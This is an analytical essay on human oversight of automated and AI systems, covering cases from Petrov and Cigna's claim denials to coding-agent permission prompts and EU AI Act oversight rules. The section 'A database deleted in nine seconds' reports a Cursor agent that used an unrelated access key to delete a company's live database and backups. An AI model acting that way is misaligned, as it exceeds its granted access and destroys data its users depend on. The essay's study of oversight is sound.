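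In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm.

According to Physics Today, Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he expected a real attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five. He also doubted the satellite system. Ground radar, a physically separate check, detected nothing unusual. But it could have picked up real missiles only minutes after the satellites did, so at first the lack of a radar detection meant little, and Petrov had to rely on what he already knew.

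Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning, as well as the gut feeling that the popular story often credits. He had no launch button. His job was to monitor the system and report to superiors, who might have rejected the warning themselves. Russia Matters notes that people still debate how close such false alarms came to causing a war.

The number of minutes Petrov had is uncertain too. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and the satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide. The incident stayed secret until the early 1990s, and accounts of it rely heavily on Petrov's memories. They also differ on which night it happened. The Register (2013) puts the alarm in the early hours of 26 September, whereas Korducki (2025) writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that Petrov started his shift that evening.

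Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds, and programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. Petrov's reasoning was good, but it could have been wrong, since an attack could have begun with only a few missiles. If he had been wrong, Soviet leaders would have lost some of the warning time the satellites were supposed to provide.

### What was missing in each case

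| Case | Time available | Understanding | Power to act | Remedy adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Not public | Poor identification of aircraft and weak links to other units | Limited by largely automatic operation | Changes to equipment, software and tactics |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes, with losses growing throughout | Staff saw the holdings but not their cause | Staff could disconnect the router, but had no guidance on when to do it | Independent review of software and risk controls |
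| Uber, 2018 | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator, about 1 second after this one looked up | The pedestrian was visible, but not the system's error | Working brakes and steering | No braking delay, extra emergency braking, a second operator and attention monitoring |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Several minutes | Many warnings at once, and little or no information about MCAS | Good at first, but harder once the stabilizer had moved far | Data from two sensors |
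| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes, but the exact number is uncertain | Expectations of a real attack, doubts about the satellites, and later the radar | Petrov could report a false alarm | Software that filters out reflections |

Time alone explains little about how these cases ended. The Lion Air pilots had more than a hundred times as long as the operator in Tempe, yet they didn't find the right response. Knight's staff had even more time, and one of their attempted fixes increased the losses.

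Calling both the Patriot and Uber cases failures of human oversight would hide that the Patriot needed more human involvement and Uber's car needed less. The Patriot had fired when more information might have revealed a friendly aircraft, so it made sense for the Defense Science Board to want people to have more say before it fired. Uber's car had left the braking to an operator who couldn't react in a second, and Uber sensibly made the car brake without waiting for a person.

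### What accident records leave out

Investigations start with something that went wrong, so we can't learn from them what share of errors overseers correct, which we need for the accuracy calculation. Suppose overseers face 1,000 dangerous faults in a year and correct 990, and the other ten become accidents. Someone who reads only the accident reports will see ten failures and no successes, although the overseers succeeded 99% of the time.

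Needless overrides are also largely missing from the record, because federal investigators don't open a case when a test driver brakes for a plastic bag. Petrov's case has the opposite bias, because he became famous for correctly distrusting a machine. It doesn't show how often people distrust machines that are right.

Hindsight makes the correct action look more obvious than it was. A timeline of the Tempe crash lists only the events that mattered and leaves out the roughly 50,000 times Uber's cars had driven that route. The 97 e-mails at Knight look like a clear warning to anyone who knows what happened at 9:30. In 2012 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether some pilots might fail to recognise the stabilizer problem quickly enough. The question now looks prophetic, but engineers raise many questions about a new aircraft, and most aren't followed by a disaster.

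A fix can also look more effective than it is when it is judged against a crash that has already happened. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the Tempe impact, according to Fortune (2019). That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid. A fairer test would use hazards they had not seen.

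The documents vary in strength. The NTSB had detailed recordings from the Uber car, while the Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the Patriot failed. The SEC's findings come from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of them.

A single accident can disprove an assumption. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots responding promptly and correctly, and two crashes showed that trained crews might not. Accidents are much weaker evidence of how often crews fail to respond this way.

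The first Lion Air crew's flight illustrates why better records of successful overrides would help. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light. He did not report that the control column had been shaking or that he had cut power to the stabilizer. The aircraft took off again the next morning, and the next crew had to work out the problem for themselves.

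## How oversight works in systems already in use

Organisations often keep records of decisions that never lead to an accident, including how many each person reviewed, how long the reviews took and how often the person disagreed with the machine. It is much harder to find out whether the person was right.

### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a program called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to check bills for some tests and treatments. The program checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If the diagnosis is on the list, the program pays the claim. If it isn't, a doctor employed by Cigna has to sign the denial.

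In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published figures from Cigna's internal documents. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to sign 50 denials. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each patient's file, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 70 people working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that manually reviewing every denial would mean hiring many more doctors. The patients had already had their tests, so the decisions did not have to be made within seconds, and the time for review was limited by what Cigna was willing to spend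 on doctors.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". In a published reply, it says that PxDx only matches codes and involves no AI, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna says the check happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and the patient's doctor can resubmit the claim with a different code or appeal. It also says that unmatched claims go to a physician in groups of no more than 50 and that the physician reviews each one individually, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

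The reply puts the denials in proportion, but the 94% figure doesn't show how carefully doctors examined the other 6%. Cigna's list of facts doesn't include a review time either. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a person still had to approve what a machine proposed.

A doctor reviewing a claim would contribute mainly by finding a reason in the patient's file to pay even when two codes don't match. A second or two may be enough to confirm the mismatch, but a computer can do that without a doctor. ProPublica describes a $350 blood test that confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and rejected a first appeal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside doctor read the file and overturned the denial seven months after the test.

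Appeals reveal few errors, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 denials are wrong, and 5% of the patients affected appeal and win. Cigna would then record 10 reversals, an apparent error rate of 1% when the actual rate is 20%.

Some patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge found that an algorithm's decision does not meet this promise just because "a medical director pushes the button", and doubted that a doctor could oversee anything in 1.2 seconds. At that stage the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so it made no finding about what Cigna's doctors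 did. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

An air strike cannot be reversed, unlike a wrongly denied claim. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army relied on it almost completely during the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to the report, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

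The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a response to the Guardian, denying that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

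Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, notes that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. There is other evidence that a tool of this kind exists. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which an Israeli military intelligence officer explained how a machine learning tool was used "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, but could not document when the army used it or how far analysts combined it with other intelligence. The evidence for the tool is therefore better than the evidence for the 20-second figure, which comes from one officer. The IDF's reply doesn't rule out that figure, because a directive to examine targets independently doesn't show how long analysts spent doing it.

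If the officer's account is right, more time alone would not have made the check much better. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but not a man. If the system wrongly marked 10% of 37,000 people, this check would miss every man among those 3,700. To catch those errors, the overseer would need independent information about what each person had done.

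*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that hurried reviews probably resulted from automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets. An army can reduce that pressure by approving fewer targets, but only if its commanders accept a slower campaign.

### Officials who override risk scores

Courts, prisons and welfare offices use risk scores to predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Officials can usually override the score, but how often they do varies widely.

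Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In Catalonia, prison staff disagreed with RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, in about 3% of cases. These rates are too low to be reassuring, because predictions about people are rarely right 97% or 99% of the time. Clerks may also accept a result because they have to justify any change to a supervisor and can blame the software for a result they accept.

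American judges override risk scores much more often, but this doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). These decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have misbehaved if released. The economists addressed this by comparing judges who received similar cases, largely by chance, but released different shares of defendants.

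The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had chosen cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to striking recent events. A court that looked only at its average result would conclude that overrides do harm, and would miss the chance to learn from the judges whose overrides work.

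Overrides can also serve a purpose other than accurate prediction. In Virginia, judges using a risk score to sentence offenders were systematically lenient towards young people, although the young are more likely to reoffend. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending, and attributed this partly to the judges' leniency. That counts against the overrides if the only aim is to prevent crime. But many people think a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old for the same offence, and a judge can understand the score and still override it for that reason.

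Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tended to override an algorithm's scores when the scores were badly wrong. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of their decisions with what the algorithm would have done alone. The algorithm would have selected Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, and the workers reduced that gap to 9 points. The effect on accuracy was less clear, so the study does not show that the overrides protected more children.

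### Colonoscopies after the AI is switched off

An overseer who relies on an AI system every day may gradually lose the skill needed to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The date of each examination determined whether the system was on, so the doctors kept working both with and without it.

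The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without the system afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

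The comparison was not randomised, and the patients in the two periods differed. The later group was slightly younger, which should reduce the number of adenomas, and included more men, which should increase it. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences. Sánchez notes that seasonal variation and other changes over time could also explain the result.

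One such change was in the number of eligible colonoscopies at the clinics, which rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI and leaving out the first 100 at each clinic. If the same doctors were doing nearly three-quarters more examinations, they may have been more tired or hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who was not involved in the study, also warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

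Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell in several clinics and among most of the doctors, and that they fell more where they had started higher. They consider this a real change in behaviour. But a clinic whose rate was unusually high by chance for three months would probably have seen it fall anyway, so the larger fall at the best clinics is weak evidence of such a change.

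The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. These are the most dangerous kind, and the study was too small to rule out a change in how many the doctors found.

A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of any type, not only adenomas, that measured 5 millimetres or more.

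| Doctors | What they looked for | Found before using AI | Found without AI after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Poland) | Adenomas of any size | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Norway) | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (Norway) | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial is evidence against a large loss of skill but doesn't rule out a moderate one. The two studies also used different AI systems and measured different things. The Norwegian figures exclude small adenomas, which may be the easiest to overlook after months of having a computer point them out.

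A hospital shouldn't assume either that its doctors will lose their skills or that they will keep them. It can check easily by switching the AI off on some days, as the Polish clinics did, and comparing the results over a longer period.

### One person as user and overseer

With an AI agent, the person who gives the instructions is usually also the overseer. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a fault in a website, for example, also has to judge whether each step is safe. Cigna's doctors had a separate reviewing role, at least officially, but the programmer is trying to finish the repair, and every check delays it.

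Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The software shows the proposed action and waits indefinitely for the user to approve or reject it. This is a good safeguard if the user reads the requests.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users get so many requests that they tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving. If an agent asks before every harmless command, its user gets into the habit of approving and is likely to approve a harmful command too.

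Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which introduced software to make some of these decisions for them. Users can also turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40%.

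Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. This is plausible, because someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. This shift would also be a sensible use of attention.

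But the figures don't establish that experienced users are better overseers. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up on it before they became experienced. Users may also interrupt to add a forgotten instruction rather than to prevent harm. And the figures don't show whether users were watching closely during the other 91% of turns.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions are useful when the agent detects that it is unsure, but they are unlikely to come up when it is confidently wrong. Its longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A user who comes back after 45 minutes has a lot to read before they can judge what the agent has done.

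### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described how an agent had deleted his company's main database. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it went like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when its login details didn't work.
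2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which it assumed belonged only to the test copy.
3. It found an access key in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key for managing web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and all of them were gone within nine seconds.

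PocketOS could not undo the deletion, and its most recent separate backup was about three months old. Railway later recovered the data, but in the meantime Crane's customers had lost access to their bookings.

Nine seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in driving experiments, but Crane's team had no warning. They would also have had to work out that the agent had mistaken a volume of live data for a test copy. Stopping the agent after it sent the command would not have helped, because Railway's computers were already carrying it out.

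A permission request might have helped, but only if it made clear what the volume contained. A programmer who saw a command with a long identification number could easily have made the same assumption as the agent. Railway could have prevented the loss without relying on anybody's attention by keeping the backups elsewhere or delaying the deletion for a day.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

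Mitchell and colleagues argue that the trouble goes deeper than badly designed permission requests. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To oversee an agent, people need to know what it is doing, think critically about it and understand the task well.
2. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves.
3. Agents take over the work and leave people to approve it.
4. People who oversee agents therefore gradually become less able to oversee them.

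They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". The claim extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators to people who use agents at their desks. An agent also produces far more to check than a control panel does, including its reasoning, its plans and its exchanges with other programs. In one study they cite, experienced developers coped by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and by assuming that code that passed its tests was correct.

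The second premise is the weakest, because it isn't clear how fast people lose these abilities or how much practice would preserve them. Much of the evidence in the paper comes from people's own reports or from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The colonoscopy studies measured skill directly, but their results conflict. The slogan is also wrong about the cause of any loss of skill, which is delegation rather than oversight. A programmer who oversees an agent in the morning and writes code by hand in the afternoon might keep their skills, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI.

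They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train the next version accordingly. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such plans, which are even harder to check. This could happen without anyone intending it, but the paper gives no measured case.

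Mitchell and colleagues respond to three alternative views, including the view that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The difference between searching and acting is real, but Anthropic's figures give some support to the view that people will adapt, since users change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. It is unknown whether these changes improve their oversight.

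Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did, will solve the problem. They object that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no screen design can help someone who has been approving requests for six hours. The experiments on explanations in medicine support the first objection. The second is a good reason to limit people's hours, and it also supports relying less on approvals.

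The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers make AI systems better at doing what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, that laws and safety policies require oversight now, and that some failures are unavoidable when an agent serves people with conflicting needs. Their reply is convincing for now but less convincing as a permanent answer, because if agents become much more reliable, human overrides will add more errors than they remove unless the overseers improve too.

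Manheim and Homewood prefer tests and formal guarantees for complex software changes, but Mitchell and colleagues think people must assess agents as they work, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. Both have a point, and the PocketOS case suggests how to combine the two approaches. Nobody could have listed every mistake the agent might make, but a rule against deleting live data would have stopped this one without anyone having to understand it.

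### What a quick approval means

Suppose two programmers each receive 200 permission requests, 4 of which would do serious damage if approved. One rejects those 4 and approves the rest. The other rejects 4 harmless requests at random and approves the rest, including all 4 dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 98%, so a manager who looks only at that figure can't tell them apart.

Review times are only slightly more informative. An experienced programmer can correctly approve a command that lists the files in a folder in half a second, while a slow approval may come from someone who read every line or someone who was taking a phone call. A time shorter than anyone needs to read the material, such as 1.2 seconds for a patient's file, rules out a careful review, but a longer time doesn't prove that one took place.

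Changes in overseers' behavior over time are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people approve faster while their approval rate stays the same, whether they take no longer to review complicated actions than simple ones, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Even these signs are ambiguous, because an overseer who disagrees less often than last year may be tired or may be using a better agent.

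Planting known errors among the agent's actions, as researchers did with medical AI, gives more direct evidence of how well an overseer catches errors, but a precise estimate requires many planted errors. If an overseer catches 7 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 35% to 93%. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones, which may be subtler.

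Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to meet the measure rather than review carefully. If a company requires at least 30 seconds per approval, some employees will decide to approve after one second and then wait until the 30 seconds have passed.

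## What laws and standards require

Few legislators have set a minimum time for each approval. Most laws on human oversight require competent people who are able to intervene, and leave companies to work out how much time those people need. The clearest exception is a regulation for cars, which gives drivers at least 10 seconds to take over.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, judging who can repay a loan, and policing. Annex I lists laws on products such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is either a product covered by these laws or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment.

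In the Act, a provider is a company that puts an AI system on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The table follows the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

| Clause | Requirement | Understanding | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Implied | Implied |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Implied | Implied |
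| 14(3) | Oversight measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Required | Not mentioned |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Required | Not mentioned |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Required | Not mentioned |
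| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Implied | Implied |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Implied | Implied |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Required | As long as the check takes |

The clauses on understanding are mostly about the AI. They would require that the doctor with the stroke patient be able to learn that the system is unreliable on blurred scans, but no clause mentions what the drug will do or how a delay will affect the patient. The IET's phrase "potential impacts" covers both. A provider could reasonably reply that doctors already know these things, but a new operator of an unfamiliar machine may not.

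Article 14 also requires the provider only to enable overseers to understand the system, not to ensure that they do. The clause on automation bias is especially easy to meet formally, since a warning in the manual makes people aware of the bias. Awareness may not help much, since flawed advice lowered the scores even of doctors trained in AI in the Pakistani trial.

No clause in Article 14 specifies how much time a person must have to intervene. The Article arguably still requires enough time, because nobody can effectively oversee a system that causes harm before they can react. Uber's test car had working brakes and steering, so its operator could intervene in the sense of Article 14(4)(e). But an alert 0.2 seconds before impact was too late to help prevent the risk, which is the aim of Article 14(2). A court might well accept this argument, but it would still need evidence of how much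 time the operator needed.

Article 14(5) gives the strongest protection for time to intervene, although it sets no minimum in minutes. If a camera system identifies a passer-by as a wanted person, the deployer may not act on the match until two people have confirmed it, however long that takes. The same approach would not work for an emergency brake, where waiting causes the harm. The rule has a large exception, because national or EU lawmakers can waive the double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

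### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

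The Article doesn't say whether "support" includes enough colleagues to share the work. A well-trained person with full authority who reviews 200 decisions an hour has only 18 seconds for each, and whether their employer has broken the law depends on how a regulator interprets "support".

The provider could settle the matter by stating in its instructions, for example, that one person can review at most 20 decisions an hour. The deployer would then have a legal duty to follow a tested limit. However, the provider has a commercial reason to leave out such a limit, because it makes the product more expensive to use. The Article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

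Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets time limits for keeping logs and for requesting police authorisation, but no minimum time for human review. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material in a targeted search must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The logs could help oversight if they record when each decision appeared and when somebody approved it, since an inspector could then calculate review times like those ProPublica found at Cigna.

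### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives August 2028 as the end of the main roll-out.

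A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. For example, a company that sells the first copy of a recruitment system to a private employer in November 2027 could still sell identical copies in 2029. Software that changes often will probably lose this exemption sooner, although the amendment's explanatory text doesn't specify which changes count as significant.

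The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems meant only for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance do not qualify under the first part, according to the explanatory text. An AI system that reduces a reactor's cooling water to save energy has no safety purpose, but a mistake could cause an explosion. It should count under the second part, though a provider might argue otherwise.

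Machinery has moved to a separate law, so Article 14 will not apply directly to, for instance, an AI safety component in an industrial robot. The Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The explanatory text lists the articles that the new rules should reflect, but the list does not include Article 26, which covers the duty to assign competent overseers. A factory's duty to assign such overseers to a robot may therefore have to come from workplace safety law.

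A general duty to train staff has also become weaker. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Once Article 26 applies, it will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

### Guidelines and European standards

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain which systems are high-risk. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the Act's requirements. A company would look there for help with what "effectively overseen" means in practice.

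Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the EU AI Act, human involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. For example, a bank can't avoid the Act's high-risk rules by having an employee approve every credit score.

European standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into something engineers can check. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard in support of the Act, which covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system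 for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the date of its entry into force. A company with excellent quality management could still give its customers' overseers too little time to intervene.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. An earlier plan combined the subject with record-keeping and transparency, as AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*, from Spain's AI agency, shows. Human oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, has headings for several problems that Article 14 leaves open:

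- the "reaction timeframe"
- cases where it is technically infeasible for people to intervene in real time
- overload and conflict
- tests for automation bias
- moving the system to a safe state

The draft also distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously, which is promising because an overseer needs a different amount of time for each. The headings don't specify a number of seconds, and the clause on reaction timeframe shares a single page with two others, so the draft is unlikely to give engineers a detailed method. DIN took comments until 7 October 2026, and the text may change.

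International guidance on human oversight of AI systems is also being drafted. BSI, the British standards body, issued a draft, *BS ISO/IEC 42105 Information technology* (2025), for comment in November 2025. Such guidance can help a company design oversight, but does not by itself impose requirements.

Whatever the final standard contains, someone will have to test for compliance. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what Article 14 expects of overseers, including the ability to interpret the AI's outputs, remain aware of automation bias and decide when not to use an output. An assessor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but testing whether people press it when they should requires an experiment with realistic errors, and the result may not hold for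 another hospital or a new version of the software.

### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

Adding a person to the process does not exempt a system from the AI Act, but it can exempt a decision from a restriction in data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. The restriction no longer applies if a person is genuinely involved in the decision, so organisations have an incentive to add someone for appearances.

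European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that define genuine human involvement, which the GDPR does not. The involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who never opens the file does not meet that test. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final decision.

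Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

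| | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Where the idea of meaningful involvement appears | Guidelines on the GDPR | The statute |
| Solely automated significant decisions | Banned unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents | Generally allowed with safeguards, but restricted where they use sensitive data such as health records |
| Right to ask for human intervention | Yes, where a contract or consent is the basis | Yes |
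| Minimum time for the reviewer | None | None |

The British law therefore puts more weight on correcting decisions afterwards. That suits a refused loan much better than a wrong dose of medicine.

The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to respond when somebody asks for human intervention. This limit protects people from waiting too long, but it doesn't set a minimum time for the reviewer to consider the decision. Both laws require the organisation to be able to show that it complies, so a regulator could ask for review times and the share of decisions that reviewers changed.

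These rules may change again. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508 comes closest to the IET's requirement on time, although it barely covers AI. It measures process safety time from the dangerous failure, not from the alarm. For certain safety equipment, detecting a fault and reaching a safe state must together take less than the process safety time. The standard sets no universal limit because engineers have to calculate the time for each hazard, as they do in the process and nuclear industries.

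The standard also recognises that a person can be part of a safety-related system, for example by reading a warning and closing a valve. Engineers must then justify the operator's performance, as they must for the system's other components. The hazard analysis must cover human factors and foreseeable misuse. A company that relies on a person to reduce a risk has to estimate how often that person will fail, so the standard leaves less room for an overseer in name only than the AI Act does.

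IEC 61508's second edition, from 2010, mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults in software, and recommends against it at the three higher of its four safety integrity levels. *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies, fills some of the gap. It classifies an AI system in two ways:

- by its use, such as making decisions inside a safety function, helping engineers to develop one, or working outside it with only an indirect effect
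- by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology, which ranges from fully, through partly with additional methods, to not at all

A simple learned formula that engineers can inspect might fall into the class that existing standards cover. A large neural network that recognises pedestrians would more likely need additional methods. The report also describes using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, so that protection doesn't depend only on a person's reaction. The report contains no requirements, so a company can't claim to comply with it, and it doesn't specify how much time people should have to respond.

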